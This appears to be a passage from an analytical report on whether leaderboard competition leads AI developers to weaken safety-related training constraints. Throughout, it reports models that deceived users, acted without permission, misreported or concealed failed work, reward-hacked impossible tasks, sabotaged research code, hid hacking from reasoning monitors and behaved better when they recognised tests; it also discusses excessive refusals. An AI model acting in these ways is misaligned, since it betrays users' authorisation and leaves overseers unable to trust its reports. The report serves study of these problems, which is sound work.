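On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a much larger sacrifice than a few leaderboard points. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that in internal tests the model had acted deceptively, done things without the user's permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within the task, acting with authorization and reporting its actions openly.

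Those habits come close to deference, and OpenAI gave up every headline score GPT-6.1 would have earned. That loss can't be measured without the model's results. OpenAI's best public model remained GPT-6 Astra until GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November, and in October Moonshot could advertise a 7.5-point lead over Astra on Terminal-Bench.

A release standard makes dropping a training constraint riskier, though it doesn't directly forbid it. In the race between Norwell and Pinder, first place was worth $10 million more than second. If dropping the KL penalty raised the chance that Pinder's model would fail the standard by 20 percentage points, the expected loss would be at least $2 million. That would cancel most of the $2.4 million Pinder saves by dropping the penalty at turn 1, but less than half of the $4.8 million it saves at turn 5. The standard therefore helps most early in the race, when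 dropping the penalty saves less money.

The cancellation could also suggest that OpenAI's training lacked a constraint, since it produced a model that ignored users' permissions and the company noticed only at the end. No public evidence shows whether a missing constraint was the cause.

### Leaving written reasoning out of the reward

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning is honest. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it argued that monitoring the reasoning meant not training it to follow policies or please users. In March 2025, a team at the company found that penalizing a coding agent for writing about its hacks reduced hacking at first, but with heavier training the agent kept hacking and stopped mentioning it. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI,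 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly urged developers to protect this kind of monitoring, though the recommendation didn't bind their employers.

The OpenAI team called what a developer gives up by leaving a model's reasoning alone a "monitorability tax". The developer can't use the reasoning to correct bad behavior during training, even when that would help in the short run, and can't directly train it to be shorter or easier to read. For coding agents, this probably lowers headline scores only slightly, since recipes like DeepSWE's already base no reward on what the model writes along the way. Because leaving the reasoning alone fits so well with training for the score, it is weak evidence that developers resist pressure to raise scores.

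Outsiders can't easily tell whether every developer kept to the practice through 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, including when the model tries to evade a monitor, so the company was at least still measuring the ability that the practice is meant to protect. A developer can also break the practice by accident, if the program that calculates the reward reads text it shouldn't. Anthropic disclosed errors it found in its training and monitoring while developing Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders would rarely learn of such errors unless the company told them.

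### Anti-hacking measures that may cost no points

Some safety measures, most obviously repairing the verifiers used in training, don't require a developer to choose between safety and leaderboard score. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehavior, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took engineers about 50 minutes for each task they fixed or discarded. At that rate, a training set of 20,000 tasks would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work, if every task needed attention. A large developer can afford that. A small one may not be able to, but if it skipped the repairs, it would be sacrificing safety to save money, which it might do even without a leaderboard.

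An agent that has learned to fix bugs honestly can score lower than one that has learned to find loopholes if the benchmark has leaks, as the version of SWE-bench Pro in the Cursor audit did. On a benchmark without leaks, the honest agent should score at least as well. Benchmark makers can therefore remove most of this disadvantage by closing the leaks, without any help from developers.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested an even cheaper measure, which was to present hacking as acceptable in the training instructions. Without that change, a model trained in coding environments that it could hack learned to do so. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage the research project's own code. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked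 as an agent. With the changed instructions, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior disappeared. Preventing the hacking and making the safety training more varied also helped.

Changing the instructions takes almost no effort, and the model can still hack, so the developer keeps any points that hacking earns. Even a company that cared only about rank could adopt this measure, so its use would be poor evidence that a developer is willing to accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. It does suggest that developers can avoid some of the harm from training on outcome reward without losing rank.

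### Hacking rates and coding scores together

A harsh trade-off between score and good behavior should make models hack more as their coding scores rise. Anthropic included tests of hacking in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports a model's risks and abilities. The tests use tasks with no honest solution, so an agent must either hack or fail. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives these rates:

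| Type of impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning against hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | No warning against hacking | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | Warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering and hacked less in all four cases. It also hacked less when told not to, whereas Opus 4.6 hacked more often in the computer-use test after the same warning.

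Fable 5 improved on a related measure, how often a model gives dishonest summaries of its coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), drawing on the system card, reports a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 also scored 29.3% on the hardest part of the FrontierCode benchmark, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. The two comparisons use different older models, so they don't measure progress from a single baseline, but honesty and coding ability both rose over the same period.

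*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 comparison of developers by the safety company Gray Swan, based on 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring system or overstep a boundary to finish a task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but far too narrow to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates. Although the Gemini 4 models cheated more than Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon scored lower than Fable 5.2 on the coding benchmarks in Anthropic's launch table.

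A training constraint can hold down coding scores even when scores rise and hacking falls. Suppose last year's model scored 60%, and this year's scores 70% with a constraint and 73% without it. A developer that keeps the constraint improves on both measures but still scores three points lower than it could have. The figures do rule out a trade-off so steep that no developer can lead on coding scores without accepting more hacking. However, the developers with the lowest hacking rates also have some of the largest budgets, so they may be able to pay for both high scores and low hacking rates.

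The rates themselves may also be unreliable, mainly because models increasingly recognize tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two Claude models took a forbidden shortcut in one environment, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. On closer reading, though, Fable 5.2 had described some of its solutions falsely. It also exploited a flawed Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, which peralice had made harder so that honest work wouldn't easily reach the target. The post is based on a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

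According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the models' behavior, or in which direction, so a low hacking rate could be partly due to models behaving better when they suspect an audit.

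A model can also do well on one measure of honesty and worse on another. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate in Gray Swan's test, but Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that it concealed failed coding work twice as often in OpenAI's internal testing. Owen does not make clear what it was compared with. When Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.1, it raised its overall assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026).

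### Rules that would cost points

Most of the measures so far limit misuse or cheating. Fewer protect deference to human control, and rules that did would be more likely to lower a model's leaderboard score. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, includes such rules. According to the trade publication THE Journal, it ranks human control above capability and above finishing the task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

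On a benchmark, such a model would score zero on any task it could pass only by breaking a rule. Those tasks might be rare on a well-repaired test, but on the original SWE-bench Pro, where agents could look up the answers, following the rules could have lowered the model's score a great deal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to revise it before letting it guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore a statement of intent, and it remains to be seen whether Microsoft will keep the rule once it lowers the company's rank in a comparison.

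At least one leading model already on sale shows signs of caution. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, gives advice on turns that end before the work is done, on approvals, and on "caution that builds up". Fable 5.2 still led its rivals on several coding benchmarks. Some of the behavior the guide describes may be a defect that Anthropic would like to remove, since an agent that stops early isn't necessarily deferring to anyone. The guide is meant to help users change the behavior with instructions, so anyone running a benchmark can change it too.

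### The skeptic's reply

A skeptic could still argue that developers keep only the constraints that don't affect the scores they advertise. The table shows what developers gave up for each measure.

| Measure | What it restricts | Known or likely cost | Effect on headline scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's data removal | Training on cyberattack material | 9.5 points on an in-house hacking test | Unknown, probably small |
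| Claude's safeguards | Use of the model for some security and biology work | About 38 points on GPQA Diamond if refusals count as failures | Perhaps 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| OpenAI's cancelled release | Release of a model that acted without permission | A whole product launch | All the model's scores |
| Unrewarded reasoning | Use of written reasoning in the reward | Less control over the reasoning | Probably little |
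| Repaired verifiers | Reward for hacking | Labor | A loss on leaky benchmarks, little or none on sealed ones |
| Microsoft's draft code | Working around rules to finish a task | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

The reply fits Moonshot well. The company could remove hacking material and leave general coding alone because the two are partly separable. A KL penalty or a horizon limit affects everything the model learns, so a developer can't keep it from affecting performance on the advertised benchmark. The developers that kept the KL penalty don't refute the skeptic either, because they mostly kept it to stabilize training, which can raise the score.

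The skeptic's claim that advertised scores come first fits the other two costly cases less well. Anthropic has kept its safeguards through three releases, even though they have apparently lowered its score on a benchmark where the leaders are less than a point apart. OpenAI withdrew a model entirely because of its behavior toward users, which no coding leaderboard measures. Both companies were under other kinds of pressure, but neither put advertised scores first in these cases.

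Neither case shows a developer keeping a training constraint that protects deference and lowers a headline coding score by a known amount. Moonshot could provide something close, since it has trained versions of K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts and could run both on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so Moonshot would need to run each one many times to detect a loss of a point or two, which is about the margin that decides first place.

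## Whether leaderboards or other forces explain the changes

A developer can drop a KL penalty or raise a cap on episode length for reasons unrelated to leaderboard rank. Customers pay for agents that finish long tasks, and developers want models that speed up their own research. Many teams also copy a published recipe along with its settings, as the UloRL team did with DAPO, and several developers wanted to save memory. In any of these cases, the first three conditions for displacement could hold without the fourth, that competition over scores was the reason. Telling these explanations apart requires finding situations in which they lead to different choices.

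### Where the explanations diverge

The entries below are inferences from each motive taken alone.

| Explanation | Stopping to ask | Reward hacking | Models kept in-house | After a benchmark's retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard pressure | Less, since it costs points | More where the benchmark leaks | Constraints stay, since there is no rank to gain | Training changes to suit the next target |
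| Customers | More where wrong guesses are expensive | Less, since faked work fails later | Constraints stay, unless the model helps build a product | Little change |
| In-house research | More when a researcher is there to answer | Less, since it spoils experiments | Constraints loosen here too | Little change |
| Copied recipes | Depends on the recipe | Depends on the recipe | Same settings as public models | Little change until a new recipe spreads |

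Leaderboards, customers and in-house research all favor longer episodes, so a higher cap is almost no evidence of a developer's motive. Whether an agent asks the user questions is better evidence, because customers and leaderboards can favor different behavior. Suppose a customer gains $10 from each correct change to a program and loses $50 cleaning up each wrong one. On ambiguous requests, an agent that guesses is right 60% of the time, so the customer loses an average of $14 per request. If the agent asks first, answering takes $1 of the customer's time and raises the success rate to 95%, for an average gain of $6. The customer should prefer a guess only if the agent guesses right more than 93% of the time. On SWE-bench, guessing would score 60% on these tasks and asking would score zero.

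Copying is the hardest explanation to separate from competition, because teams tend to copy recipes that scored well. Suppose ten teams train with a KL penalty and ten without it, and that dropping the penalty adds 0.6 points to a team's score. Han and colleagues measured that gain for plain GRPO in mathematics. Suppose also that other differences between the teams make their scores vary with a standard deviation of three points. The top score then comes from a team without the penalty about 60% of the time. If all 20 teams adopt the winner's recipe, the penalty will more often than not disappear everywhere, even though no team weighed it against a rank. Competition over scores would have helped remove the constraint from the field, but none of the teams that copied would meet the fourth condition. Copying could also bring the penalty back if a recipe that kept it scored just as well.

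### Pressure from customers

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts revenue growth at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. More revenue also lets developers buy more computing power for their next model. A high leaderboard rank may bring in some of that money, but developers would want agents that finish customers' work even without leaderboards.

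Anthropic's September 2026 update of its Fable and Mythos models looks more like a response to customers than to leaderboards. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company meant the new versions to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Fewer refusals would also raise a Terminal-Bench score, so either customers or leaderboards could explain that change. But data sharing has no effect on any coding score, and Terminal-Bench scores are based on finished tasks rather than cost.

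The clearest documented case of a developer weakening a restraint in its own reward involves users' approval, not a leaderboard. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, that made it alarmingly flattering. techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* reports that the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward. OpenAI said this may have weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The case nearly meets the third condition, since the company had a restraint and weakened it. But OpenAI described the weakening as a side effect, and the extra reward came from users' ratings, not a headline score, so the case suggests that customer feedback can weaken a constraint even when no benchmark is involved.

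### Strong models with no launch table

Companies pay attention to how a launch table looks. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's announcement page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the score shown for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on a hard mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours on September 3, then rose to 83% by the next day. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead looked much larger for a while. These changes to OpenAI's reported scores provide no evidence about how it trained the model.

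Models that never appear in such a table offer a useful comparison. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These models would be difficult to explain if headline scores were the only reason to train hard. However, a company may train a model for launch and hold it back only after seeing how it behaves, in which case its engineers still had a launch table in mind during training.

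Anthropic's "Model 2" is a cleaner case because the company says it never meant to release it, so this strong coding agent had no leaderboard rank to win. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. The comparison still isn't perfect, since methods Anthropic tries out on such a model, or data the model generates, could end up in products that do compete.

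Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, gives a reason a developer might train a model like this anyway. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he says that companies are trying very hard to make their models good at AI research. Much of that research is suited to training that rewards outcomes. For example, a developer can give an agent eight chips, ask it to train a small language model, and reward it for reaching a set level of error sooner. The developer can also see partial progress, which is rarely possible with a mathematical proof. Greenblatt, who is guessing as an informed outsider, says companies are "presumably" training on such tasks already.

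A better in-house agent helps its developer build the next one, which is a stronger reason to train for finished tasks than a few places on a leaderboard. The benefit could be large. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes their finding that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Outcome reward also works best on such tasks.

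How the companies trained these models is mostly unknown. Mills credits the rapid gains partly to reinforcement learning and adds that more capable systems get better at gaming their rewards, but doesn't mention KL penalties or limits on episodes. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Patel guesses, without giving a source, that reinforcement learning now takes close to half of the computing power.

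The in-house models show that developers have a motive other than rank, but not that this motive led anyone to remove a constraint. It is unclear whether Anthropic used the same penalty and caps for Model 2 as for the models it sells. If it did, leaderboards would be an unlikely reason for those settings.

Reward hacking, at least, doesn't seem to depend on public competition. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of the AI company Hugging Face. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces reward hacking to training on stand-ins for what people want, such as unit tests in place of working code. A company with no rivals would have the same problem if it used the same tests.

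### After SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked answers. This changed the benchmark developers were aiming for, while customers' needs and the companies' research plans stayed much the same. If leaderboard pressure had been shaping training, training should have changed too.

OpenAI announced changes to what it reports and to the evaluations it builds, but said nothing about how it trains its models. It didn't need to change its reward, because the benchmark it recommended instead, SWE-bench Pro, also accepts a fix only if the tests pass. A developer could keep the same objective, with or without a KL penalty, and switch to training tasks that looked more like the new benchmark. Such a shift would produce the rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores, but so would better models or leaked answers.

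The open projects show no turning point either. Song and colleagues dropped the penalty the same month the benchmark was retired. In May, the Aryabhata developers reported that they had dropped theirs, but BoostAPR still used one, as did SWE-MILE in September. These projects are a poor test of what happens when a target disappears, because many researchers were still using SWE-bench Verified. Xu, Zhu and colleagues, for example, reported CodeLift's score on it in October.

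Developers seem to have moved on to new tasks without changing the training objective. Leaderboard pressure and the rival explanations all predict this, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. Even a developer that had dropped a KL penalty purely to win on SWE-bench Verified would have had little reason to restore it for a successor benchmark with the same scoring rule.

GDPVal, a benchmark mentioned in OpenAI's announcement, would be a better test because it is scored differently. Professionals write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Unlike a unit test, a reviewer could give credit for a frank note that part of the work is unfinished. If developers competing on GDPVal began to train on reviewers' judgments instead of test results, their training objective would have changed to match the benchmark's scoring. According to the announcement, OpenAI also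 has a use for coding scores that is unrelated to rank. It tracks them under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for preparing for severe risks from its models.

### Rivals that chose differently

Competing companies have not ended up with similar training, as they should have if competition left them no choice. Their models' hacking rates differed widely in Gray Swan's December comparison, and Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google faces much the same competitors whichever model it is training, so each model's size and training details must matter a great deal, although its cheaper models may serve customers who tolerate more hacking.

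Developers also differ in how they treat the KL penalty. DeepSeek kept it and adjusted its strength by subject, while Mistral and Together AI dropped it. However, the differences in penalties and the differences in hacking rates come largely from different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have the lowest hacking rates but rarely disclose their penalties, so outsiders can't check whether the developers that kept a penalty also have models that hack less.

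METR's work contains a hint that developers differ in how closely they train for benchmarks. METR estimated that scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models alone, and at 1.4 times for all developers' models together. According to Bot Mutiny, one possible reading is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The other is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR did not choose between them.

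This variation suggests that leaderboards don't force companies to drop the constraint, though they may still put pressure on them. Norwell and Pinder, the companies in the game, would also choose differently depending on how close each is to the next rank and how much it values the constraint. In his conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt calls the eventual balance unclear but describes one possible outcome, in which companies accept trade-offs to reduce hacking only until a model is worth deploying widely. Customers would then set the limit, and a company selling to banks might tolerate less hacking than one selling cheap autocomplete.

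Following one developer over time would be more informative than comparing several. If leaderboard pressure drives the changes, a company should loosen a constraint when a rival is slightly ahead and be readier to keep it when the company has a comfortable lead. Ant Group is the only developer known to have dropped the KL penalty partway through training a model, which it did with Ring-Zero. Tang and colleagues timed the change by the stage of training and do not mention a rival's launch.

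### What insiders have said

Current and former staff often talk about competition, but mostly in relation to whether to release models or build them at all. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared they would put profits ahead of safety. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks, who said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

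Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, is the most useful witness because he was both critical and specific. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reports. Companies in that race want a more capable model whether or not it ranks on a leaderboard. But eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon does not believe Anthropic is currently cutting corners on safety. He worries that even a careful company could eventually accept greater risks to avoid falling behind. His view is the closest thing to a denial from someone with no obvious reason to flatter the company, though he was speaking of safety in general and may never have considered a KL penalty.

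The claim that comes closest to an accusation is about OpenAI's "code red" of late 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to drop other work and improve ChatGPT. Built In, a technology site, claims in an analysis that internal memos show OpenAI rushed GPT-5.2 despite known problems, putting speed above safety. Built In says OpenAI raised the alarm because Google's Gemini 3 had beaten it on major benchmarks and was drawing users away from ChatGPT. Even if this account is right, OpenAI faced both pressures at once, and Built In identifies no training constraint that OpenAI removed.

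Better-sourced reporting on the same period points to competition over products. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, interviewed ten current and former employees, who said the company moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT as Google and Anthropic caught up. Several senior people left over the change, including Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy. This is evidence that competition affects what a laboratory works on, but it doesn't show that engineers removed terms from training objectives as a result.

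FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) recounts OpenAI's own postmortem on its flattering GPT-4o update. The company said it released the update despite its expert testers' concerns and withdrew it three days later. The testers objected to a finished model, and nothing in the account suggests that benchmark rankings influenced the release. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes rivalry pushing companies toward decisions they might otherwise avoid, but one of its main examples is OpenAI's deal to supply models for classified networks, hours after Anthropic had lost Defense Department business.

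Official statements mostly describe restraint. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work, which is the opposite of shortening a safety measure to meet a launch date. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, and in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) Altman presents this as a promise kept. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time and had reason to look careful. Still, Astra did come out later than planned, which is easier to verify than OpenAI's intentions.

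Nobody in this testimony from 2025 and 2026 describes managers rejecting or cutting short a safety-motivated training choice to protect a score or a launch date, and nobody specifically denies that it happened. Silence is weak evidence when employees have confidentiality agreements. A more ordinary explanation is that an engineer who turned off the KL penalty to stop a run from stalling would probably not think of it as a safety decision, and so would have no story to take to a reporter.
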